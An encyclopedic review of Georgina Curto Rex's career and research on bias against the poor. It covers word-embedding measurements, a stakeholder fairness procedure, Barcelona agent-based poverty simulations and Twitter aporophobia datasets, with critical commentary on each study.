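# Georgina Curto Rex: career and research on AI and poverty

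## Education, early career and the doctorate in Barcelona

Georgina Curto Rex is a researcher who trained in Barcelona. She studies prejudice against poor people in artificial intelligence (AI) systems and in online language, and uses computer simulations to test anti-poverty policies. She is Senior Researcher and Team Lead at the United Nations University Institute in Macau (UNU Macau), according to her United Nations University staff profile, *Georgina Curto Rex*.

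### Before AI

She earned her first degree, in translation and interpreting, from the Autonomous University of Barcelona in 1999 and an executive MBA from IE (Instituto de Empresa), a business school in Madrid, in 2005. EINA's profile *Georgina Curto Rex* gives these dates. She began teaching strategy and management at EINA, a design school in Barcelona, in 2006. She had also founded a design publishing house, which she ran until 2007, and she worked as Head of Projects in the research and development department of Deutsche Börse Group, the German stock exchange company. She also worked for Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, advising people who were starting businesses. EINA lists among her work a 2009 volume from the agency on twenty cases of research collaboration between universities and companies.

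She moved into research with a research master's at Ramon Llull University in Barcelona. Her later employers describe the degree differently. United Nations University describes it as economics research, while *Georgina Curto Rex*, the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's biography from her next post, describes it as research in management sciences.

Curto Rex's doctorate is formally in Business and Territorial Competitiveness, Innovation and Sustainability. That is the name in the official documentation at Universidad Pontificia Comillas, which runs the programme jointly with Ramon Llull and the University of Deusto. United Nations University shortens the name to "Sustainability", while the Notre Dame lab lists the doctorate as "AI ethics", the subject she wrote about. Her school within Ramon Llull was IQS School of Management, not ESADE, which is another of the university's schools.

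### A thesis on contempt for the poor

The subject, aporophobia, came from moral philosophy. It means the rejection of, aversion to or contempt for poor people because they are poor. Adela Cortina, a philosopher at the University of Valencia, coined the term and published a book on it in 2017. She had noticed that people who reject poor foreigners often welcome rich ones, which suggests that some apparent xenophobia is a dislike of poor people.

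In 2019 three IQS academics, Flavio Comim, Mihály Borsi and Octasiano Valerio, formed a team with Curto to work on the idea. In May they went to Valencia to meet Cortina. Comim and Borsi recall in IQS's *Look into the eyes, not at the poverty* that the philosophy inspired them but they wanted to measure the phenomenon. They also recall that hardly any academic work on it existed in English.

Comim became Curto's supervisor. IQS's *Flavio Comim, PhD* lists poverty, inequality and the capability approach among his research areas. The capability approach is Amartya Sen's and Martha Nussbaum's view that we should judge well-being by what people are able to do and be, not only by what they own. It gives aporophobia an economic significance that it might otherwise lack. If landlords and employers turn a person away for looking poor, that person can do less with the same income and is therefore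 poorer on Sen's view.

Curto defended the thesis, "Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion: An Analysis of Bias Against the Poor", on 13 May 2022, according to IQS's *Tesis doctorales leídas/Defended theses since the beginning of the program* (2024), and passed cum laude. The jury consisted of Cortina, Ramón López de Mántaras of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Spanish National Research Council (IIIA-CSIC), and Txetxu Ausín of the council's Institute of Philosophy. Curto had worked on the thesis in collaboration with IIIA-CSIC and eVida, a research group at Deusto, according to IQS's *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*. Aristos Campus Mundus, an alliance of the three universities behind the doctoral programme, funded the work.

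Two parts of the thesis became papers, one measuring bias in word data and the other presenting a procedure for managing bias in AI development. She also proposed using an agent-based model to see whether less aporophobia would mean less poverty. In this kind of computer simulation, many artificial individuals follow set rules and the researcher observes the overall result.

### Looking for aporophobia in word embeddings

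Curto, Jojoa Acosta and colleagues (2022), in *Are AI systems biased against the poor?*, trace the prejudice to the belief, which most people would call benign, that society gives everyone an equal chance. If it does, those who stay poor must be to blame for their poverty. The premise is doubtful, since by a figure they cite, only 7 per cent of people in the poorest fifth in the United States reach the richest fifth in their lifetime. Yet because of this belief, governments have to show which poor people merely had bad luck before they can justify helping them, and poor people who absorb the contempt come to expect failure.

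To look for traces of this in language, the team used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Arrows for words with similar uses point in nearly the same direction, so the angle between two arrows roughly measures how closely the words are associated in the text.

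The team used three ready-made collections. The first, from Google News, has 300 numbers for each of some 3 million words and phrases. The second comes from 2 billion English-language tweets, and the third from Wikipedia and an archive of news text. The Google collection uses Word2Vec, a method that learns by predicting words from their neighbours. The other two use GloVe, which works from counts of how often words occur together.

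To choose words to test, Curto and her co-authors started with 17 expressions that Cortina uses for rejection of the poor and expanded them to 262 favourable and unfavourable words, including synonyms and antonyms. They sorted the list using a scale from the psychologist Gordon Allport's 1954 book on prejudice. The scale ranks the ways people express prejudice, from mere belief, through hostile talk and avoidance, to discrimination and physical attack.

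For each word they measured the angle θ to "poor" and the angle to "rich". With A and B as the two lists of numbers, the formula is

cos θ = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

where A · B means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the arrows. Taking the arccosine turns this into an angle in radians. The "aporophobia bias indicator" (ABI) is the difference between the two angles:

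ABI(word) = θ(word, "rich") − θ(word, "poor")

A positive value means that the word lies closer to "poor". Take "substandard" in the Google News collection. Its cosine is 0.519 with "poor" and 0.066 with "rich", which gives angles of 1.025 and 1.505 radians, or about 59 and 86 degrees. The ABI is 1.505 − 1.025 = 0.480, the highest of all the words for which the article prints results. A few others show the spread:

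| Word (Google News) | Angle to "poor" | Angle to "rich" | ABI |
|---|---|---|---|
| substandard | 1.025 | 1.505 | 0.480 |
| inferior | 1.113 | 1.416 | 0.303 |
| disgust | 1.394 | 1.605 | 0.210 |
| fear | 1.395 | 1.551 | 0.156 |
| contempt | 1.479 | 1.536 | 0.057 |
| hate speech | 1.415 | 1.435 | 0.020 |
| sympathy | 1.400 | 1.552 | 0.152 |
| attractive | 1.424 | 1.284 | −0.140 |

All 26 unfavourable words in the printed Google News results are closer to "poor" than to "rich". Among the favourable words, "attractive", "pleasure" and "taste" are closer to "rich", while "sympathy", "politeness" and "goodwill" are closer to "poor". The team considers this second group a stereotype too, because people expect these qualities of subordinates. That is possible, but "sympathy" may be close to "poor" because people write about feeling sympathy for the poor.

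Bias also differs among the three collections. Words for beliefs, such as "inferior" and "mediocre", show more bias in Google News than on Twitter, while words nearer the violent end of Allport's scale, such as "insult" and "hate speech", show more on Twitter. Curto and colleagues had not expected the belief words to show more bias in Google News, because professional journalists write most of its content.

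The team's check with 166 neutral words, such as the names of plants, animals and planets, helps show how large an ABI must be to be meaningful. Nearly all of these words leaned slightly one way or the other, but only four by about 0.1 or more. By that standard, 17 of the 26 unfavourable words stand out from the neutral ones. The nine that don't include "contempt", "insult", "aversion" and "hate speech", which are among the words closest to what Cortina meant by aporophobia. The Google News data therefore provide much better evidence of a link between "poor" and low worth than of one between "poor" and open hostility.

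Even the link with low worth has a rival explanation. "Poor" also means "of bad quality", as in "poor results", and "substandard", "mediocre" and "inferior" are near-synonyms of that sense. The highest scores in the study are therefore the least informative about poor people. The same ambiguity might explain the surprising result for Google News, since journalists often write about poor results. The authors acknowledge the double meaning, ask readers to treat the results with caution, and recommend a further study with terms such as "homeless" and "unemployed". They add that the double meaning itself needs explaining, though that is more a task for historians of language than for a study that measures angles. The links with "disgust" and "fear" are harder to explain this way, because nobody uses those words as synonyms for "poor", although negative words may cluster together whatever their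 topic.

The article presents its results as the first data to show bias against the poor, but *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (Rozado, 2020) had already reported negative associations with middle-class and working-class status in popular embeddings. Working-class people are not necessarily poor, so Curto's team can still claim to be the first to show bias against the poor specifically.

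The measurement also does not directly answer the title's question. The team measured embeddings, a component that developers might build into a system for sorting job applications or searching documents, for example. An association in the embeddings shows a pattern in how the source text used words. Whether a system built on them treats poor applicants worse depends on the task, the other data and what the developers do with the output, so finding out requires testing the system's decisions. The authors fairly call their indicator "intrinsic and preliminary", and developers can use it to decide where to look for problems.

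### Fairness as a continuing agreement

Curto and her supervisor argue that nobody can completely remove bias from machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs derive their rules from data. They posted the argument as a preprint, *Fairness* (Curto and Comim, 2023), in March 2023 and published it in a journal that July, in *SAF* (Curto and Comim, 2023). By then Curto had moved to the University of Notre Dame in the United States.

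Part of the argument is psychological. People cannot examine every individual they meet, so they sort others into categories and generalise from experience. Some of these generalisations are wrong, which makes them prejudices. Shared prejudices become stereotypes, which people pass on through language, so they end up in the text and records that machines learn from. Because this sorting is part of how people think, there will always be more prejudice to find.

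The other strand concerns fairness. Computer scientists have proposed several mathematical definitions of it, and these conflict. Imagine a lender with two groups of 100 applicants, where 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second would repay a loan. A lender that could predict this perfectly would approve exactly those 90. This satisfies equality of odds, because everyone who would repay gets a loan, whichever group they belong to. But it violates demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, because the lender approves 60 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. To achieve parity, the lender must refuse people who would repay or lend to people who would not. Unless it ignores repayment altogether, it will make those mistakes at different rates in the two groups, which violates equality of odds.

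This second strand seems the stronger of the two. Better data might almost eliminate a prejudice, but no data can determine which definition of fairness a lender should give up, and philosophy does not resolve the question either. Under one application of John Rawls's theory of justice, a recruitment program should favour candidates from worse-off areas, while under theories that start from group identity, it should favour members of groups that have suffered discrimination.

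Curto and Comim conclude that a system's stakeholders, meaning everyone it affects, have to agree together on what is fair in that system and keep revising their agreement. This conclusion assumes that agreement is what makes a choice fair. They take that premise from Cortina, who describes fairness as an agreement people could reach in dialogue if others really took them into account, and from Jürgen Habermas, who holds that people with different values still share a capacity to reason together. Readers who think some outcomes are unjust no matter who consents to them will not accept the premise.

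Their procedure is called the Stakeholders' Agreement on Fairness, or SAF. It has nine steps, which they number from zero:

0. The development team studies the political, social and legal setting and makes a first estimate of the system's impact. It identifies the stakeholders inside and outside the company and agrees on fairness objectives with their representatives, who may conclude that nobody should build the system at all.
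1. The team documents what users need, including users from vulnerable groups, and justifies the order in which it ranks their preferences.
2. It recruits a diverse membership and enters the risks of bias in the business plan.
3. It invites stakeholders into the design sessions and draws on their personal experiences of exclusion.
4. It trains the model on data that it has chosen for quality over quantity, after checking for blind spots and for indirect stand-ins for what it wants to measure.
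5. It adds algorithms that reduce bias, because real-world data will not match the values in the agreement.
6. It tests each known risk separately, revises the prototype with users' feedback, and looks for new biases that arise once the system interacts with its surroundings.
7. At launch it publishes indicators of the system's effect on stakeholders and asks them to take part in validating it.
8. It monitors the system, reports openly on the biases that remain, and goes through the process again whenever it revises the model.

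A measure like the ABI would belong in step 4. Most existing tools for that step deal with gender and race, and Curto and Comim call such classifications too coarse. They take their own list of vulnerable groups from human rights treaties. It includes people who face discrimination on grounds of "property" and "social origin", so it can include poor people.

The parties to such an agreement are not equals. A bank can send lawyers and engineers to a meeting that a person who has lost their home may struggle to attend. Curto and Comim raise this problem, drawing on earlier critics of participatory design. Powerful participants may discount what vulnerable ones say, which would make the imbalance worse. Another risk is "participation washing", in which a company consults people to make what it already planned to do look respectable.

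Curto and Comim reply that the development team must discuss how to handle unequal power before it invites anyone to participate, and bring in outside experts if necessary. The objectives must be public. Participation counts as effective only if the system meets the agreed objectives on bias and the stakeholders judge their participation a success. Whatever the parties agree, Curto and Comim add, the result should satisfy demographic parity, and a disadvantaged group should not make up the majority of those the system rejects.

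The floor is probably the most useful of these protections, because it holds even when the weaker side has bargained badly. It also seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper. Curto and Comim had criticised mathematical criteria, including demographic parity, as a mechanical view of fairness, yet the floor uses one of those criteria to limit what stakeholders may agree to. The other protections depend heavily on the developer, whose team picks the stakeholders, runs the meetings and decides when to call for help. Publication and the stakeholders' verdict would put some pressure on a company that ran the process in bad faith. But the paper has no rule for what happens when the parties fail to agree, and it leaves the guidelines for checking compliance to future work.

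The paper states that nobody had yet tried the process on a real system, and it advises companies to begin with a pilot project whose stakeholders are easy to identify. That is sensible for a first trial, but it would not show how well the process works with people who are hard to find and have little time for meetings, which is true of many poor people.

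## Simulating anti-poverty policy with Barcelona's AI research institute

The simulation Curto proposed in her thesis became a joint project with researchers at IIIA-CSIC, and she continued it from Notre Dame and later from UNU Macau. Carles Sierra was the institute's director when the project began. Nardine Osman, a senior scientist there, worked on building human values into AI systems. Nieves Montes was writing a doctorate, supervised by Sierra and Osman, on software agents that take account of norms and values. Alba Aguilera, also at the institute, was first author of the joint papers from 2024. Curto co-wrote the joint papers, which list her affiliations as IQS, EINA, Notre Dame and later UNU Macau, but never the institute.

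### The norm-optimisation proposal

*A Norm Optimisation Approach to SDGs*, a 2022 paper by Curto, Montes and colleagues, sets out the plan. (The SDGs are the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, the first of which is to end poverty.) The paper starts from the argument in Curto's study of word embeddings that belief in equal chances leads people to blame the poor, and applies it to policy. It argues that governments that rely on equal opportunity to reduce poverty may therefore deepen contempt for the poor and make voters less willing to pay for help. It adds that no government could fully equalise chances anyway, because children grow up in different surroundings.

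The argument is more about what people believe than about the policies themselves. A government can fund scholarships without suggesting that people who don't get one are lazy. The team relies on writers such as the political philosopher Michael Sandel to link the rhetoric to the stigma, and cites no measurement of contempt before and after a policy. They also report that Americans overestimate social mobility while Europeans underestimate it. People who think the poor have little chance of escaping poverty have less reason to blame them, so the argument should be weaker in Barcelona, where the team later applied it, than in the United States.

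The "norms" in the title are laws and policies with adjustable numbers, such as a tax rate. Each number has a permitted range, and the search covers all the combinations of values within those ranges. For each candidate set of values, a computer would run a simulated society several times, because chance affects every run, and score the results on "minimum poverty" and "maximum fairness", which here means no discrimination against the poor. The team favoured a genetic algorithm for the search, which keeps the best-scoring sets, mixes their values to make new ones, and repeats.

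The team would then calculate each norm's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average improvement from adding that norm, taken over every order in which the norms could be added. The plan also gave the simulated people prejudices, based on a survey the team would conduct, and these would limit which norms each person accepted.

The proposal won the AI for Good Track Project Award at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Vienna in July 2022, according to the University of Notre Dame's *ND postdoc Georgina Curto Rex accepts the AI for Good Track Project* (2022). IJCAI's *CALL FOR PAPERS* shows that the conference had just begun to accept "project collaboration ideas", so the award was for planned work. The project's website, NOA-Poverty's *A Norm Optimisation Approach to tackle poverty*, gives Curto's Notre Dame address as the contact and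 lists two charities as partners, Cáritas and the Barcelona homelessness organisation Arrels Fundació.

### How the Barcelona model works

By December 2022, Montes, Curto and colleagues had dropped the individual prejudices from the planned model because they found too little psychological research to base them on. In *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* (2022), discrimination would enter only through the law. One example is Spain's minimum income, for which applicants needed residency, a home address and a bank account. Someone living on the street may have no address to give. Another is a fine of €100 to €600 for misusing public furniture, for instance by sleeping on a bench.

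Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) built and ran the model in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* The simulated city is a 10-by-10 grid with workplaces, schools, hospitals and leisure spots placed at random. Its 100 agents have attributes such as age, gender, income and rent, drawn from city statistics for four districts and from charities' data on people missing from those statistics.

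The way agents decide comes from a model of the Covid-19 pandemic by the computer scientist Frank Dignum and colleagues. Each agent has needs in four categories, taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy:

- physiological: food, shelter, sleep and health
- safety: clothing, financial security, employment and education
- belonging: friendship, family and intimacy
- esteem: freedom, status and self-esteem

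An agent's available actions depend on whether it is employed, unemployed, retired or homeless. Only an employed agent can go to work, and only a homeless one can go to a reception centre for food and shelter. Other actions include going home, leisure and buying food. An agent can only buy food it can afford.

At each step the calculation runs as follows:

1. The satisfaction S of every need n, a number between 0 and 1, decays: S(n) now = γ × S(n) before. The decay rate γ is also between 0 and 1 and depends on the need and the agent's status.
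2. The urgency of the need is U(n) = 1 − S(n).
3. Every available action a gets a score. For each need, the computer multiplies the urgency by E(n, a), the satisfaction that the agent expects from the action. It adds up the results within each category, multiplies each sum by the importance of the category, and adds the categories together.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest score, and each need's satisfaction rises by 0.5 × E(n, a).

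In an example with invented numbers, a homeless agent has only three needs and chooses between the reception centre and a leisure spot. Every need decays at γ = 0.8, physiological needs have an importance of 1, and belonging has an importance of 0.5.

| Need | Before | After decay | Urgency | E, centre | E, leisure | After the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
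| Shelter | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Friendship | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The centre scores 1 × (0.6 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.80) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.60) = 1.06. Leisure scores 1 × (0.2 × 0.60) + 0.5 × (1.0 × 0.60) = 0.42. The agent goes to the centre, and its satisfaction rises to the values in the last column.

In the Barcelona runs, agents choose in this way only from five in the afternoon. Working hours and sleep are fixed.

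The law consists of six if-then rules. Beatriz Fernández Gensana, head of the legal team at Arrels, helped the researchers select and interpret the policies, and specialised charities helped them label each one as aporophobic or not.

| Rule | Who it applies to | Effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unemployment benefit | Unemployed agents, monthly | Wealth +700 | Non-aporophobic |
| 2. Minimum income | Agents with no wealth, monthly | Wealth +735 | Non-aporophobic |
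| 3. Housing | Homeless agents, monthly | A home, and status changes to unemployed | Non-aporophobic |
| 4. Fine | Agents with money who sleep on the street or steal food | Wealth −500 | Aporophobic |
| 5. Prison in place of the fine | Agents without money who do the same | Prison, and a debt of 500 | Aporophobic |
| 6. Eviction | Agents with no wealth, monthly | Loss of home | Aporophobic |

Prison satisfies none of an agent's needs, so they all go on decaying there.

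### Results of the 64 combinations

The team ran all 64 combinations of the six rules, from none to all, ten times each over four simulated months. They measured inequality in final wealth with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything.

The three non-aporophobic rules together gave the lowest Gini, 0.405. This was 18.8 per cent lower than with no rules, so the Gini with no rules must have been about 0.50. The three aporophobic rules together raised it by 20.8 per cent. The share of agents in the lowest wealth band, labelled "bankrupt" in the paper, was 24 per cent with no rules, 7 per cent with the three non-aporophobic rules and 39 per cent with the three aporophobic ones.

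Two rules account for most of this. Unemployment benefit alone cut the bankrupt share to 8 per cent, while the prison rule alone raised it to 37 per cent and increased the Gini by 18.3 per cent. Each of the other four rules, including the minimum income and housing, raised the Gini by about 3.5 to 4.7 per cent on its own. The highest Gini, 0.600, came from combining all the rules except unemployment benefit. Adding a minimum income and housing to the aporophobic rules therefore did not visibly improve equality.

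The small increases may partly be chance, since the Gini varied between runs of the same combination by about 0.02, or 4 per cent of its value with no rules. Even so, it is odd that the share of bankrupt agents rose from 23.8 to 26.6 per cent under the minimum income, which gives money to agents who have none. Aguilera and colleagues explain that the payment affects all agents equally, but the rule in their table pays only those with no wealth. The rise looks more like a problem with how the rule works in the model than a finding about minimum incomes.

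The experiment also involved no optimisation. The amounts in the rules were fixed, and there were only 64 combinations, so the team could try them all. Those 64 results were enough for a Shapley calculation, which would have measured how much of the pattern comes from unemployment benefit and prison, but the article does not include one.

### What a run of the model adds

Much of the outcome follows from the rules by arithmetic. A rule that takes 500 from people who sleep on the street makes them poorer, and one that adds a debt of 500 to people who have nothing lowers the bottom of the distribution. The direction of these effects is clear without a simulation, but running one shows how often agents trigger each rule, which depends on what they choose to do, and how the rules combine. It was not obvious beforehand that the prison rule would do much more damage than the fine. However, the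 results apply to Barcelona only if the agents sleep rough, steal and run out of money about as often as people in the city do.

There is little evidence that they do. The agents' profiles come from real data, but the team set the decay rates, importance weights and expected satisfactions that determine their behaviour by adjusting them in trial runs until each type of agent behaved plausibly. The article does not compare the final wealth figures with the city's. The four districts also leave out the Raval, where most of Barcelona's homeless people are, according to the team's later work.

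A deeper problem is that the model has no variable for discrimination. The labels come from outside the model, and swapping them would not change any agent's wealth. In effect, the experiment compares benefits with penalties. To isolate discrimination, the team could keep payments the same and change only how the law treats people, for example by paying the minimum income with and without requiring a home address. Montes, Curto and their co-authors had identified that requirement in 2022, but the simplified rule in the 2024 article omits it. The team also assumed that everyone knows the rules and that officials apply them perfectly, so no agent can be wrongly turned away.

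The project was motivated by the suggestion that redistribution may be losing its effectiveness, yet the rule that increased equality the most in the model was a cash benefit. The model gives some support to the modest claim that punishing people for being homeless makes them poorer. It gives much less support to the claim that reducing contempt for the poor would reduce poverty, which the project set out to test.

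Aguilera and colleagues call the model a proof of concept. They acknowledge that wealth inequality is not the same as poverty, and want later versions to report homelessness and evictions, cover more policies and use a fully representative population. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at UNU Macau, including Curto, have since adapted the model to explore policies chosen by language models.

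### Artificial populations with values

The next papers replace parts of this design. *Agent-based Modeling for Policy-Making in Inequity Contexts* lists three components under development: a more detailed population, a new way for agents to make decisions, and a simulation used to evaluate norms by people's real opportunities.

In *Value-Enriched Population Synthesis*, Aguilera, Albertí and colleagues (2024) set out to give each artificial resident of Barcelona political views, priorities and values as well as an age and an income. No single source holds all this information, so they combined five, including city statistics on 1.6 million people, census records for 120,000 and a survey of values with 1,300 respondents. They linked more than seventy attributes in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which attributes depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each link. A program can then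 use the network to generate artificial people one at a time.

The method joins the sources only through the basic attributes they share, such as age, gender and nationality. Numbers of friends come from one survey and trust in other people from another, so the method can capture a connection between the two only if those shared attributes explain it. A survey of 1,300 residents is also likely to include very few homeless people, whose motives matter most for this project. The team produced the method and an initial network for Barcelona, but left fully validating the population and using it in a simulation to future work.

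### Homelessness and the capability approach

In 2025 the team stopped basing decisions on Maslow's hierarchy. In *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025) object that the hierarchy ranks everyone's needs in the same order, whereas the capability approach treats all the central capabilities as essential. They cite interviews in which people in poverty gave health and safety from violence the same priority as relationships with others. A homeless person may also urgently want shelter but avoid social services, because they value security and do not trust the people offering help.

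Their alternative is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step choice. Each state describes a person's circumstances and resources. Laws and personal obstacles set the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and so determine which actions are possible. The possible actions represent the person's capabilities, and the model's rewards represent what the person needs and values. Unlike the earlier model, this one records what an agent could not do as well as what it did. It can therefore distinguish between two agents with the same wealth when only one is allowed to see a doctor.

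This paper offers a proposal and a worked example but reports no experiment. It does not yet settle how to combine urgent needs with longer-term values, which it describes as the novel part of the work.

*Barriers to Healthcare* (Aguilera, Curto and Osman, 2025) applies the idea to Barcelona's requirement that people register as residents to use primary care. Emergency care is open to all. People without a permanent address can register only after repeated contact with social services, and many never register. Salut Sense Llar, an organisation of doctors who treat homeless people, helped the team choose the problem, and Fernández of Arrels shared a proposed law on homelessness.

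In the July 2025 version, the simulation has two equally sick agents, but only one is registered. They learn by trial and error over 300 practice rounds. An agent earns 10 points for seeing a doctor or engaging with a social worker, loses 5 for failing or not trying, and loses 100 if its health collapses and it ends up in hospital. The unregistered agent has to engage with social workers twice before it can register.

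Both agents learned to recover fully. The registered agent needed two visits to the doctor, while the other needed seven actions, including five visits. At €30 a visit, care for the two cost €210. By the paper's calculation, it would have cost €120 without the registration rule, because each agent would have needed only two visits.

The unregistered agent takes longer because the rules require it to register first. Its extra healthcare cost comes entirely from three additional visits to the doctor, and the article does not explain why an equally sick agent should need them. In the rules as described, failing to reach a social worker damages an agent's health, but meeting one does not.

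The wider case for open access to primary care rests on other studies the researchers cite, in which primary care for homeless people improved the treatment of chronic disease and reduced emergency visits and hospital admissions. Their simulation could not test these effects, because they made social workers always available and medical care always successful, and neither agent ended up in hospital. For the next stage they plan at least 500 homeless agents, social workers who are sometimes unavailable, limited hospital space and treatment that can fail. Queues and missed contacts could then produce results that are not obvious from the model's rules.

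## Measuring online hostility to the poor at Notre Dame

Curto joined the University of Notre Dame, in Indiana, in summer 2022 as a postdoctoral fellow at its Technology Ethics Center. Some sources instead name the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, which funded the position, according to the University of Notre Dame (2023). From mid-May 2023, she spent the summer as a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley's Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public.

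In late March 2024, the University of Notre Dame's *Guest lecture on AI, Machine Learning, and Poverty* still listed her as a postdoctoral fellow, and as "incoming faculty" elsewhere in the university, at the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society. She was an Assistant Research Professor there by 11 July, when she gave the talk announced in ELLIS Alicante's *Using AI bias for good* (2024).

While the Barcelona simulations continued, she began a series of studies of what people wrote about the poor with Svetlana Kiritchenko, Isar Nejadgholi and Kathleen Fraser of the National Research Council Canada, a government research organisation. Her earlier word-embedding study had measured associations between single words.

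### An overlooked kind of toxic language

The first, *Aporophobia: An Overlooked Type of Toxic Language Targeting the Poor* (2023), covered several months of English posts on Twitter (now X). The team compared posts about poor people with posts about rich people. According to the University of Notre Dame's July 2023 summary, the 100 words most strongly associated with the poor included many about alcohol, drugs and mental disorders. These associations are better evidence of attitudes to poor people than the earlier result for "substandard", because "addicted" isn't a meaning of "poor". But the words alone don't show hostility, since a charity worker may use the same ones as someone who despises addicts.

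The team also found that most programs for detecting social bias in online text did much worse with language that disparages the poor than with, for example, hostility to women or immigrants. A platform relying on them would miss much of the contempt for poor people. The paper won one of two outstanding paper awards at the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, part of the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2023 meeting in Toronto.

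### Crime and poverty in eight countries

In *The Crime of Being Poor* (2024), Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues compared how often Twitter users in different countries linked poverty with crime. They collected English tweets from 25 August to 23 November 2022 that contained phrases such as "the poor", "poor people", "homeless" or "on welfare". They did not search for "poor" alone, which avoided the double meaning that had weakened the word-embedding study.

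The team split the tweets into sentences and worked out which country each came from, mostly using the locations users gave in their profiles. This produced 486,281 sentences from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, India, Nigeria, Australia, South Africa and Kenya. About two thirds were American and fewer than 1 per cent Kenyan.

A sentence counted as linking crime and poverty if it referred to the belief that poor people as a group tend to break the law, or to the punishment of people for being poor, such as jailing someone who cannot pay a fine. Sentences criticising the belief or the punishment also counted, because the team took them as evidence that the problem exists. A country's rate therefore measures how much its users discuss the link, not how many of them believe in it.

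Two of the researchers labelled 907 sentences by hand to test large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. The link appeared in 12 of 400 randomly sampled sentences and in 151 of another 400 that contained words such as "police" or "steal".

The two annotators agreed on 97 per cent of the random sample, which is less impressive than it sounds. Two people who each said "yes" at random 3 per cent of the time would agree on about 94 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

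κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that gives roughly (0.97 − 0.94) / (1 − 0.94) = 0.5, and the published value is 0.49. Kappa was 0.74 for the sample with crime words, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

The team then used the best-performing model to sort all the sentences. The American and Canadian tweets linked crime and poverty more often than those from the other countries, including South Africa, which has more poverty, crime and inequality. An analysis of themes also showed more negative attitudes to poor people in the American and Canadian tweets, so criticism of the police probably does not explain the whole difference.

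The comparison depends on the model making errors at similar rates in every country. Curto and her co-authors argue that individual labels are not critical because they compare totals, but small differences in error rates matter when the sentences being counted are rare. Suppose that 3 per cent of sentences in each of two countries actually make the link, and that the model catches them all. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sentences in the first country and 3 per cent in the second, the second country's rate will look about 50 per cent higher. With 50 test sentences per country in each sample, the team could not have detected such a difference in error rates.

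They suggest the same explanation as in the word-embedding study, which is that people in the United States and Canada tend to overestimate social mobility and so blame the poor. The results fit this explanation, but the eight countries differ in many other ways, and the paper offers it only as a partial explanation.

Poverty and crime are correlated. Americans from the poorest tenth of families are 20 times as likely to be in prison in their early thirties as those from the richest tenth, according to a figure the paper cites. Curto and her co-authors argue that the public can greatly overestimate the correlation, and that it does not justify treating poor people as criminals. They add that heavy policing of the poor produces convictions that seem to confirm the stereotype. These are good reasons to object to the stereotype, but the study did not measure how much people overestimate the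 correlation.

### The dataset and taxonomy

The next paper, *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2025), used tweets from the same three months and separated those expressing the writer's own contempt from those describing other people's. Non-profits and government organisations that specialise in poverty guided the labelling. Curto and her colleagues thank Arrels and Cáritas, which had also supported the simulations, and Motels4Now, which houses homeless people in South Bend, the city beside Notre Dame.

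Few tweets about the poor are openly hostile, so a random sample would have wasted most of the annotators' time. The team instead used a program to group 600,000 tweets into 142 topics and picked 15 that seemed relevant, such as crime, drug abuse and blame. They drew tweets from these topics as evenly as they could across regions and months. Two people labelled each tweet, and the team settled disagreements by discussion.

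| Label | What the tweet does | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Expresses the writer's own aporophobia | 520 | 29% |
| Reporting | States or criticises the aporophobia of others | 723 | 40% |
| None | Neither | 573 | 32% |

The annotators had initially agreed on 71 per cent of the tweets, with a kappa of 0.57. The final 1,816 tweets form a public dataset called DRAX (Direct and Reported Aporophobia on X). The team chose topics where they expected hostility, so the 29 per cent is not an estimate of how much talk about the poor is hostile.

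About 35 per cent of the North American tweets were directly hostile, compared with 25 per cent of those from Africa and Oceania and 18 per cent of those from South Asia. European tweets had the highest share of reporting. Each regional sample had only 202 to 377 tweets. Direct hostility was most common in tweets about drug addiction and mental health, and in those about immigrants and refugees. Some writers set immigrants and refugees against the homeless, saying that a country should house its own homeless first.

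The taxonomy classifies a text at three levels:

- type of speech: direct or reporting
- degree of action, from Allport's scale: hostile talk, avoidance and fear, discrimination, physical attack, or extermination
- theme, such as substance abuse, crime, laziness, poor hygiene, or unequal enforcement of the law

One tweet in the dataset reads "Typical, the law is meant only for the poor." It counts as reporting because the writer is complaining about how others treat poor people. The treatment is discrimination, and the theme is unequal enforcement. The statement "poor people tend to abuse alcohol" is direct, hostile talk on the theme of substance abuse. A tweet denying that most poor people are violent would also count as reporting, because the team holds that even a denial acknowledges the stereotype and may reinforce it.

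At its second level, the taxonomy allows discrimination, attack and extermination only as reporting, on the grounds that a tweet can describe these acts but not commit them. But the paper's example of extermination, a sentence saying that poor people should be euthanised, expresses the writer's view and so fits the definition of direct speech. The annotators did not have to resolve this contradiction because they labelled the tweets only as direct, reporting or none. As a result, nobody has tested whether people can apply the two finer levels consistently.

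The team trained several models on the first two months of tweets and tested them on the third. They scored them by F1, which combines precision P, the share of a model's labels that are right, with recall R, the share of true cases it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

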